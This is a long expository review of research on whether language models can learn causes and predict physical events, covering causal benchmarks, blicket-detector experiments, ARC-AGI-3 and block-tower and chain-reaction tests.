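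A reader learns passively, but can learn from other people's actions. Text contains the results of interventions, including failed ones, as well as conclusions such as "smoking causes cancer". A laboratory report describes what the experimenters changed and what happened next. A recipe includes a warning that the bread will not rise without yeast. Somebody on a repair forum writes that they replaced the fuse and the lamp still did not work. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

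The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning causes from text. A few reliable reports that someone pushed a barometer's needle down and the weather stayed fine would be strong evidence that the needle doesn't control the weather. But written reports of interventions are weaker evidence than proper experiments. People take remedies when they feel ill, often recover anyway, and then recommend the remedy. They are also less likely to write about something that made no difference.

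Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training resembles experimenting. A model encounters a word in many contexts, so it can learn which changes in wording affect what comes next, much as a scientist learns by varying one condition at a time. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because nobody varies the words independently of the events they describe. Sentences about low barometer readings mostly come from days of low pressure, so varied wording alone would not show whether the needle affects the weather.

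Even when a model has evidence from interventions, correlations may outweigh it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models from scratch on numbers from simulated systems. In the test systems, two quantities usually moved in opposite directions even though raising one raised the other, a misleading correlation like the one between the drug and survival in the earlier example. Training on a larger share of interventions made the models predict larger effects, but did not make them better at predicting the direction.

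The records available to a model when it answered made a much bigger difference. The table shows the results for 50 systems. In the remaining cases, the model predicted almost no effect.

| Records available to the model | Right direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 4 |

When Xun removed the observations from the input of the model with mixed records, the model began to use the interventions correctly. So it already had the ability, but misleading correlations had suppressed it. These models were tiny and handled numbers rather than prose, so the result gives reason to worry that language models might weigh evidence this way, but doesn't show that they do. However, a similar difference appeared in models with nearly a billion adjustable connections.

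Reinforcement learning lets a model make interventions of its own. For example, it can change a line of code and find out whether the program then passes its tests, so it no longer learns only by reading.

In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model to choose experiments. The model suggested settings for the variables in a simulated system, and the training favoured suggestions that helped a separate program learn the most about the system. With five variables, that program's typical error was 0.61 when the model chose the experiments and 1.99 when a standard statistical method chose them. Without being instructed to, the model concentrated almost all its experiments on the causes of variables that had several causes, a strategy recommended in causal theory.

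The setup made this easier than real science in two ways. The model was told which variables affected which, and only had to find out how. The researchers also chose the best of four suggestions by running all four in the simulation, which in a laboratory would take four experiments instead of one.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could learn how to experiment without doing any experiments in training. They argued that recordings of an expert can teach a learner to change each variable and see what happens, and that the learner can then use the results to reach a goal. If it experiments properly on a new system, it will have the interventional data that the theorem requires.

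They tried this with systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed every time. In the recordings, an expert set each variable in turn, then made the change that would raise a chosen variable the most. A program learned only by copying the expert's moves. D never affected E in the training systems, but in the tests D was either E's strongest cause or on the main path to it. The program ran its experiments, found the new connection and used it, scoring close to the best possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlation.

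The program could also adjust its experiments. With ten variables, only five of which mattered, it followed hints about which ones to test, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination. But when it could only observe a new system, it no longer did well.

The final experiment used Chinchilla, a text-only model trained only to predict the next word. In a game described in words, the model had to pick the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, without being told which feature mattered. It could first change objects and see which choices earned a reward, much as preschoolers test beads on a machine. It had four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. It could then work out when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

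This is good evidence that a model can learn from text alone how to look for causes. It is weaker evidence about how well a model would experiment unaided, because the researchers picked examples that worked well and gave the model a short list of actions to choose from. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that learn by acting to be more reliable than models that learn passively.

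A learner can therefore learn how experiments work without acting. But to find out what causes what in an unfamiliar system, it needs to intervene, read about someone else's interventions, or already know enough about the system to make the right assumptions.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to them.

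A skipper can see only a barometer and cancels a trip whenever a storm is more likely than not. After an ordinary low reading, the chance of a storm is 0.72, so the skipper cancels. If the skipper learns that the needle is stuck, the chance is only 0.31, so the trip should go ahead. A skipper who knew only that storms follow low readings would cancel in both cases.

An observer who knew nothing about weather could learn about it from a skipper who always decides correctly whether to sail. The observer tells the skipper that the needle is stuck, that the pressure is certain to be low, and that something will prevent any storm with probability *q*. The chance of a storm is then 0.8 × (1 − *q*), and the skipper decides to sail when it drops below one half, which happens once *q* passes 0.375. Knowing only where the decision changed, the observer can calculate the probability of a storm under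 low pressure as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same approach for whole systems. They use the points where the best decision changes to recover which variables affect which, and how strongly, among all those that influence the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may leave out weak causes. They also proved the reverse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

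The proof depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable and with random mixtures of those changes. It also knows which change has occurred, although the theorem would also apply to an agent that coped without this information. Its decision can't affect its surroundings, just as cancelling a trip doesn't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last condition, but the theorem as it stands doesn't cover most physical actions, such as pushing a glass back from the edge of a table, which changes where the glass is.

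The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. If the training data don't determine what causes what, an agent can't learn to be this robust from those data, however strongly its training rewards good decisions.

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that do affect their surroundings. These agents can follow instructions with many steps, such as fixing a machine or, failing that, finding an engineer. If an agent does this well enough for a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent's behaviour therefore contains a predictive world model.

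The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals it can't achieve together. Suppose a switch works some of the time, and a robot will press it 100 times. The robot can aim either for more than 70 successes or for 70 or fewer. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. An observer can estimate how often the switch works by changing the number 70 and seeing when the robot's choice flips.

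The maximum error of such an estimate is

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ),

where *P* is the true probability of the result, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. If the switch works 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.20 for ten-step goals, but no more than 0.019 for thousand-step goals. So agents that handle long tasks must have learned more accurate models.

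An agent that pursues only immediate results needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses correctly.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. This version recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. An environment where a glass can break violates the third assumption, because the agent cannot return to the state in which the glass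 was whole.

A predictive model of this kind can still fail to identify causes. If two things always change at the same moment, an agent can predict what they will do next without knowing which one drives the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar surroundings.

Neither theorem shows that any actual language model has a causal or predictive model of the physical world. Someone would first have to show that the language model performs well enough under the required range of changes or goals, and no finite set of tests can establish this for every change. A language model also can't observe much of its real surroundings, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what would follow in that case. The theorems don't imply that a system that fails lacks causal knowledge, because it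 might have the knowledge and plan badly. An observer could recover a world model from the choices of a system that succeeds, but this would not show that the system uses that model to plan.

The theorems also apply however the agent was trained, so its knowledge can come from any source. A skipper who had learned about barometers only from books but handled every stuck needle and strange pressure system correctly would satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorem as fully as one who had spent years at sea.

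## Can language models find causes, or only repeat them?

A skipper who had learned everything from books could show that they understood it by making good decisions at sea. Researchers have mostly given language models a simpler test, written questions about causes. A model may already have read the answers, which isn't a problem when testing four-year-olds.

### Answers a model may have read

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) published some of the first striking results in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. In one test, they gave models two quantities and asked which was more likely to affect the other. For example, older abalones have longer shells, and the model had to say whether age affects length or length affects age. GPT-4 picked the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points better than earlier methods.

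The comparison was unusual because the earlier methods worked from measurements, while GPT-4 worked from the names of the variables. Anyone who knows that animals grow can answer the abalone question without measurements. GPT-4 had also seen the test, since it could fill in much of the dataset from memory. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models did much worse on causal questions newer than their training data.

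This kind of recall is still useful, because it can supply the assumptions that causal inference needs. But it doesn't show that the model could work out a cause that nobody had written down.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

To separate reasoning from knowledge, researchers began to generate questions automatically from formal models of causes. CLadder (2023) has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering Pearl's three levels: seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. Each question includes a description of which things affect which, along with some probabilities. In a simple one, fertiliser might affect flowering, 40% of untreated plants and 65% of treated ones might flower, and the model would have to decide whether treating a plant makes it more likely to flower. Harder questions give up to seven probabilities and include things that affect both the supposed cause and its effect. Guessing would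 get about 50% right. In 2023, GPT-3.5 got 52.2% and GPT-4 got 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

Scores have since risen substantially. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's software to make 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason before answering, and 81.4% when it couldn't.

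Clarke and colleagues doubt that this shows causal reasoning. In the fertiliser question, a model only has to identify which percentage is larger and whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. They trained a simple statistical classifier on similar clues, such as the length of the question, certain phrases and the order of the numbers, and it got 86.8% right without any causal reasoning. CLadder's questions have been online since 2023, so newer models may have picked up the same clues in training.

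They also deleted information that the models should have needed. Removing the description of what affects what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the necessary probabilities missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

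This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score proves little, but shortcuts don't explain all the results. On questions about what would have happened in a system that involves no chance, the simple classifier scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. On another type of question, the answer depended only on whether the question contained a "not". The classifier got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7%, even with time to reason. A model that had only learned shortcuts should have found these the easiest. Some of the success on incomplete questions may also come from ordinary knowledge, since a model can guess that fertiliser helps plants without seeing any numbers.

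The models' scores on a similar test, CounterBench, are harder to interpret. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers and found that every leading model scored close to 50%. But *CounterBench* (2025) reported 68.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 75.8% for GPT-4o with instructions to work step by step. The models Clarke and colleagues tested are much newer and unlikely to have lost this ability, so differences in how the questions were asked probably account for part of the gap.

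### From correlation to cause

CLadder's questions state what causes what. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, in which the model gets only correlations and has to work out which causal claims follow from them. The variables are letters instead of real things, so general knowledge doesn't help.

In a small example, A, B and C form a closed system with no hidden causes. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A and B are independent. It follows that A directly causes C. A and B would be correlated if C caused both of them, or if the three formed a chain, such as A causing C and C causing B. The only arrangement left is that A and B each cause C, like two people who each control one button on a machine and decide independently whether to press it.

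The real questions have up to six variables and are much harder. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) gives a five-variable example about whether A and C have a common effect. A model wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly concluded that A and D were not linked, and answered no when the correct answer was yes.

In the test set, only about 15% of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always said no would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

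F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's yeses that are correct and *R* is the share of the true yeses that it finds. A model that always says no scores 0, and random guessing scores 20.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.1. The best of the 17 models, a much smaller one, scored 33.4.

Training on the test's own examples raised the best score to 94.7, but that model had mostly learned what the questions looked like. Its score dropped to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they replaced A, B and C with Z, Y and X.

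Models that reason at length before answering do much better without such training. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a single prompt that outlined a standard procedure for finding causes from correlations, and it scored 66.3. They then split the procedure into four prompts:

1. Find out which pairs of variables have a direct link.
2. Find the common effects, as in the example with A, B and C.
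3. Work out the direction of as many other links as possible.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every arrangement that is still possible.

This raised the score to 83.8, and 91% of the model's "yes" answers were then correct. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64.6 to 79.8. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, draw a diagram of the correlations first, and its score rose from 32.7 to 48.3.

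Models can follow the rules for getting from correlations to causes, though in 2025 they needed help to do it reliably. Researchers supplied the procedure, which people also usually need training to carry out. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out a wider limit of such tests: they put all the necessary information in the question. By contrast, someone trying to find out why a lamp won't come on has to decide what to check.

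### Do models make people's mistakes?

If models absorb causal knowledge from what people write, they may absorb people's habits of judgement too. One test uses problems with two causes and one effect. Suppose a lamp comes on if either of two switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time. When the lamp is lit, the second switch is on in two of the three equally likely cases, so the chance that it is on is two-thirds. Learning that the first switch is on should lower that chance to one half, because the first switch is enough to explain the light. Psychologists call this drop *explaining away*.

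*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models on problems of this type. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct reasoning and explained causes away, while Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. If nobody has looked at the lamp, finding one switch on doesn't change the chance that the other is on, but people and all four models treated the two causes as somewhat related. Claude made this mistake least. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 20 models and leaves some details of the problems unstated to reveal what each model assumes.

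*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) reports another bias that models share with adults. When models experimented with a blicket detector, they reliably found the rule if a single object could activate the machine, but often failed if it took several together. Adults in Lucas's experiment also favored single-object rules, unlike preschoolers. This suggests that models pick up adults' expectations from adults' writing, though the results also fit the simpler explanation that rules requiring several objects are harder for any learner to find.

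### Transmission or discovery

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2024) argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that language models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. Such technologies are valuable because they pass on what people have found out, but they don't make discoveries themselves. Children make discoveries by testing their ideas against the world and changing them when the results don't fit.

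Their test of innovation asked how to do a familiar job without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, people could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but only the teapot helps, because its base can be traced. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models of the time chose it less often than the children did, and some much less often.

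The result is now weaker evidence about models in general because it describes systems from several generations ago. A correct answer wouldn't prove much either, because people have often written about tracing round objects, and a model could pass by repeating the trick from its training text.

Language models can do more than pass on what people already know, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a proof, which the model of that name helped to find, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous result was 240. But such a proof doesn't require experiments, whereas finding an unknown cause usually requires deciding what to try, seeing what happens and deciding what to try next.

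### Adults and models with the same machine

The blicket detector suits this purpose because the experimenter can choose a new arrangement every time, so no text contains the answer. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes a version in which the model read about a striped machine, a dotted machine and then a new checkerboard one, and had to say which of the first two the new machine worked like. Sometimes the evidence didn't settle this, and the right answer was to be unsure. According to Alderete and colleagues, the early language models GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out causes from observations like these.

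*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models more directly. The researchers gave 306 adults an on-screen machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could switch it on. For half of the adults, any one nexiom was enough, while for the rest, the machine needed all of its nexioms at once. The adults had to identify the nexioms. They were then told that there were two possible rules and asked which one applied.

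Each of the four objects may or may not be a nexiom, and there are two possible rules, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> × 2 = 32 possible answers. Testing each object alone identifies every nexiom if one is enough to turn on the machine. If the machine needs two, all four tests fail, leaving six pairs to try. A quicker method is to put all four objects on the machine and leave out one at a time, since the machine turns off only when a nexiom is missing. But a person who expects one object to be enough has little reason to start that way.

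A third of the adults chose their own tests and saw the results. Each adult in another third watched the tests and results of one person in the first group. The remaining third proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests. The table shows how they did when the machine needed all of its nexioms.

| What the adults did | Right objects | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw the results | 69% | 82% |
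| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw someone else's results | 12% | 57% |

The people who watched had the same evidence as the people who acted, so the evidence itself did not cause the gap of 24 percentage points. An active learner can test the idea they have in mind, while an observer has to work out why someone else tried a particular combination. The 12% is harder to interpret because people may be confused when they see results from a different test than the one they just planned. The figure probably reflects that confusion more than the value of acting.

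So acting helps people learn causes, as the argument about language models implies. But the adults acted by clicking on objects on a screen, which a language model can also do. Samiei and colleagues had six models choose tests in the same way. Each model had 24 attempts with each rule, and an attempt counted as solved only if the model identified both the objects and the rule correctly.

| Who chose the tests | One nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
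|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of the cases with the harder rule, and the adults solved 67%. Most of the other models did worse than the adults, and DeepSeek's chat model almost always failed. When models got the objects wrong, they usually got only one wrong, which was less common among people.

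Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below "top human performance" on this rule. However, their top humans were six people per rule, selected because they got everything right. That group scores 100% by definition, so a model could match it but never beat it. GPT-5 would also score 100% if only its successful attempts were counted. Comparing GPT-5 with all the adults is more informative, and GPT-5 scores higher than they do.

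They also say that models often explore less efficiently than people. Some did, but GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests when it solved the harder rule, compared with 11.2 for the adults who solved it. The top six humans averaged 8.5.

The experiment has some limits. The 24 attempts covered only six different arrangements, each repeated four times, so a model's results may be less reliable than one would expect from 24 attempts. All the models chose their own tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether models, like people, learn less when they only watch. The models also date from 2025.

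### When the rule changes

Alderete and colleagues made the machine less predictable. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five objects and told it that the machine needed either any one blicket or all of them. With an ordinary machine, the model always got the answer right. In the main experiment, the machine needed A and B at first. After a few successes, the rule changed without the model being told, and the machine needed C, D and E.

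They compared the plain model with two versions that had *scaffolding*, meaning extra software and instructions to organise its work. One version had a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and check the conclusion. The other had the same plan plus monitors, which used a smaller model to detect signs of trouble. If a rule stopped working, a monitor sent the main model a message that the rule seemed to have changed, with suggestions for how to investigate.

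| Version | Correct after seeing evidence of the change | Answered too soon to see any |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 73.3% (22 of 30) | 14% of attempts |
| With the plan | 93.9% (31 of 33) | 28% |
| With the plan and monitors | 95.3% (41 of 43) | 6% |

The plan made the model better at finding the new combination, but also more likely to trigger the change and then submit the old answer before detecting the change. The monitors mostly prevented that. Across all attempts, the model was right 68% of the time with the plan alone and 90% with both the plan and the monitors.

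Alderete and colleagues say that no previously tested AI system could revise its set of possible explanations when the evidence required it, and they present scaffolding as a way to add this ability. Their results suggest that the model without scaffolding could already do this to some extent. Nobody had told it that rules might change, yet it dropped the old answer whenever it saw evidence of the change. In all eight of its mistakes in those cases, it named all five objects, which do switch the machine on but include two that aren't needed. The model responded to the change but didn't do enough tests to narrow down the cause.

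People also built a good deal of their own knowledge about how to investigate into the scaffolding. They wrote the plan and a monitor for each kind of surprise they intended to test. The scaffolding still didn't help with every surprise. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions were right between 73% and 77% of the time. The monitor often detected that the machine was unreliable, but the model still couldn't distinguish a blicket that had happened to fail from an object that never worked. When the order of the objects mattered, the plain model was right 20% of the time and the full version 30%, a difference that could easily be chance.

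### Games without instructions

All of these machines came with an explanation of what to look for, but ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has no instructions. In its unfamiliar turn-based games, the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 on games that were not fully public. OpenAI lists 7.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI mentions a special setup only for Astra.

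Astra's score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model in a test that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record of long games. Its best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model has to rely on notes it writes for itself.

The gap seems to come mostly from memory. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every thinking setting, including none. With only its notes, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A person who remembered nothing between moves except what they had written in a notebook would also struggle, however good they were at working out rules. Human players keep their memories, so in this respect the harness that preserves reasoning is closer to the conditions people had. ARC Prize reports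 both scores because the standard harness allows models from different companies to be compared under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

Astra's notes give some idea of what it worked out. In one game, it listed each control's screen position beside the part it lengthened, shortened or turned. It then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured part and the second gives its new length. These notes are a small causal model because they record what the player's actions will change. In the standard harness, the model also has to work from its notes on later moves, so they are more than a commentary written afterwards.

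A third setup let Astra write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such tools.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes everyone who gave up. With its reasoning preserved and set to think as hard as possible, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Players learn something new from each action, so Astra usually needed less evidence than a typical successful person. The measure does not count reasoning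 between moves, so it does not show whether Astra also needed less thought.

This is hard to describe as repeating what people have written, because the games were new to the player and it had to learn the rules by trying things. General knowledge of how games work must have helped, but it helped the human players too. The model's training also included reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that training on text alone would have been enough.

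ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result carries over to ordinary life. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and their rules and goals are closed. A player can often learn what a control does by using it once. A glass that falls off a table sometimes breaks and sometimes doesn't, and finding out why may take many falls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with this kind of uncertainty when its machine worked only 70% of the time, but it is an older and weaker model than Astra. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well it would cope.

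## Can models predict what physical objects will do?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have invented rules, so players can learn them only by playing. A falling glass, however, obeys the same physics everywhere, and people have written about that physics at length. A language model may therefore have already learned much of the answer to a physical question. How well it does also depends on whether the question comes as a description, a picture or a video.

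### Questions in words

Tests of *physical commonsense* consist of short questions about everyday objects, such as how big or soft they are and what people can do with them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects failures on such tests. One question was whether flannel is more malleable than a baseball. Three early models answered no, and one added that flannel is more rigid.

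Another pair of questions tested whether models could reason about an unusual situation. When told that a light bulb was in a house, models correctly answered that the bulb was not bigger than the house. When told that a house was in a light bulb, they gave the same answer, although the bulb would have to be bigger to hold the house. This error matters more than the one about flannel because a model can learn from text that houses are bigger than bulbs, but to answer the second question it has to work out what follows from a situation that hardly anyone has described.

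ChatGPT made a different kind of error, contradicting itself about a teddy bear thrown into the air. It correctly gave the bear's acceleration at the highest point as 9.8 m/s² downwards, but then said that no net force acts on the bear there, which would make the acceleration zero. It also described a "force of the throw" that continues after the throw. Many of the students in the curved-tube experiments had a similar theory of motion, so the model may have learned it from people's writing.

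Song and colleagues call such failures fundamental and attribute them to a lack of physical grounding. Their examples only weakly support this, because they come from studies published in 2023, which tested older models. They also report similar gaps in models that take images, so a lack of pictures can't fully explain the failures. A perfect score on these questions today would also be weak evidence of physical understanding, since newer models may have been trained on the answers. A good test needs new situations, and most researchers have created them with pictures.

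### Judging block towers

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five multimodal models 100 photographs of real towers of two to four wooden blocks. They asked each model what colour the background was, what colours the blocks were from top to bottom, and whether the tower was stable. The first two questions checked whether a model could see the tower at all.

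Nearly all the models got the background right, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus were good at identifying the colours of the blocks. Those two were also the only ones to do better than chance at judging stability. Both did so by a small margin, and only GPT-4V's was statistically reliable. People were right 65.6% of the time, almost the same as in Battaglia's experiment with taller towers. The average human answer accounted for about 35% of the variation in individual people's answers, while GPT-4V's answers accounted for about 7%.

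The models seemed to do better when they were shown pictures of larger towers and asked how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. GPT-4V and a much smaller model, Fuyu, came close to people's results. But a plausible guess may have been enough to do this, since even the model that counted the blocks best was off by more than one on average. When asked how responsible one block was for the others staying up, four of the five models gave the same rating for every picture.

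These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores show what early multimodal models could do. The human score is still a useful standard for later models.

### Learning by building

People play with blocks as children, but these models had only seen pictures of them. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether building towers by trial and error teaches a model more general physics than studying correct examples. They mainly used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, and 10,000 simulated pictures for each task. Every tower had one block out of place, either on top or on the floor beside it.

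In the trial-and-error version, the model proposed 16 answers for each picture, such as how far to move the block sideways. A program then scored each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards the better ones. If the new tower was stable, the score was

20 × e<sup>−*d*²</sup>,

where *d* is the distance between the block and its best position. A perfect move scored 20, and a stable one that was off by one unit scored about 7.4. In the other version, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer for each picture.

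Both methods worked very well on the task the model had practised. For moving the top block sideways, the average scores were 19.999 and 20. The researchers had expected trial and error to do better on tasks the model had not practised, but the results were mixed.

| Practised task | New task | Trial and error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the top block sideways | Judging stability (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
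| Moving the top block sideways | Moving a block on the floor sideways (maximum 20) | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Lifting a block from the floor onto the tower | Moving a block on the floor sideways (maximum 20) | 5.4 | 19.3 |

The first row shows a higher score for trial and error, but the paper's text gives 0.62 for both methods, so either the table or the text must be wrong. In the last row, the new task asked for one number, but the trial-and-error model often gave two, as it had during training. Its average on valid answers was 12.8, still well below the other model's score. On photographs of real towers, models trained to judge stability by trial and error were right 60% of the time, and those trained on examples were right 59% of the time. Both did worse than people.

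The models seem to fail despite having the information they need. Even before this training, a simple program could tell whether a tower was stable from the model's internal activity. That may not require any physics, because a few pixels along the middle of the picture were enough to reveal the answer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that the models learned shortcuts for each task. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) had already found that training on examples improves performance on the practised task but doesn't reliably carry over to others.

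This counts against the idea that trial and error alone produces general physical understanding. However, unlike a child, the model made one move, received a number and never saw the tower fall. In another version, it saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own, but what it learned still didn't carry over to the single-picture task. It had not chosen those moves, and people learned less about the nexiom machine when someone else chose the tests.

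Small signs also favoured trial and error. An older model that learned two tasks in turn kept both skills when it learned by trial and error, but began to lose the first when it studied examples. Practice at moving blocks also helped that model learn to judge stability faster, though the practice alone didn't enable it to judge stability.

### Errors of seeing and errors of physics

In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish errors in reading pictures from errors in physical reasoning. Their test, CausalPhys, has 3,062 questions about pictures and videos, covering topics such as collisions, flowing liquids and which tool to use. For each question, experts drew a diagram of the relevant objects, properties and events, with arrows showing what affects what. Another language model then checked how much of the diagram appeared in each tested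 model's explanation.

| Model | Correct answers | Items named | Causal relations mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 59% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 66% | 28% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise what is in a scene but fail to work out how the parts affect each other. The gap in the table is large, but a model can encode a relation without mentioning it. In one of their own experiments, training a small model on correct answers alone raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, while the share of relations it mentioned fell from 21% to 9%. They describe this model as a guesser, but the training might equally have made it leave relations it still used out of its explanations.

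Training on explanations that followed the diagrams worked better. It raised accuracy to 71%, the share of relations to 26%, and the model's score on a separate physics test from 58% to 62%. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

Other work suggests that the two kinds of error are hard to separate. In *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) gave six leading models separate small tests of perception, such as identifying colours and hidden objects, and of physics, such as predicting motion. Scores on these tests correlated only weakly with how well the models made predictions about whole scenes. Models might have both abilities and still fail to combine them.

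Models may also give too little weight to what they see. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 videos with accompanying text. The answers depended more on what the models remembered about the world than on the videos and text. This resembles the error about the house in the light bulb, where the usual sizes of things overrode the description. *PhysVista* (October 2026), which tested models on real and AI-generated videos, still found that they were strong at recognition but that their physical reasoning was incomplete.

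### Chain reactions

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) provides the most informative results for recent models. The test uses drawings in which a character pushes a ball and sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as ledges, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. The model must predict which other characters the moving objects will kill. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

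The drawings come in pairs that differ in one small detail, which decides whether one character lives. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, with spikes under that arm and a person lying below. In one drawing the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide and the ball outweighs it, so the spikes come down, but in the other it is 1.5 squares wide, which is heavy enough to keep the person safe. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings is right about this person in only one of them, even if it describes the chain reaction sensibly.

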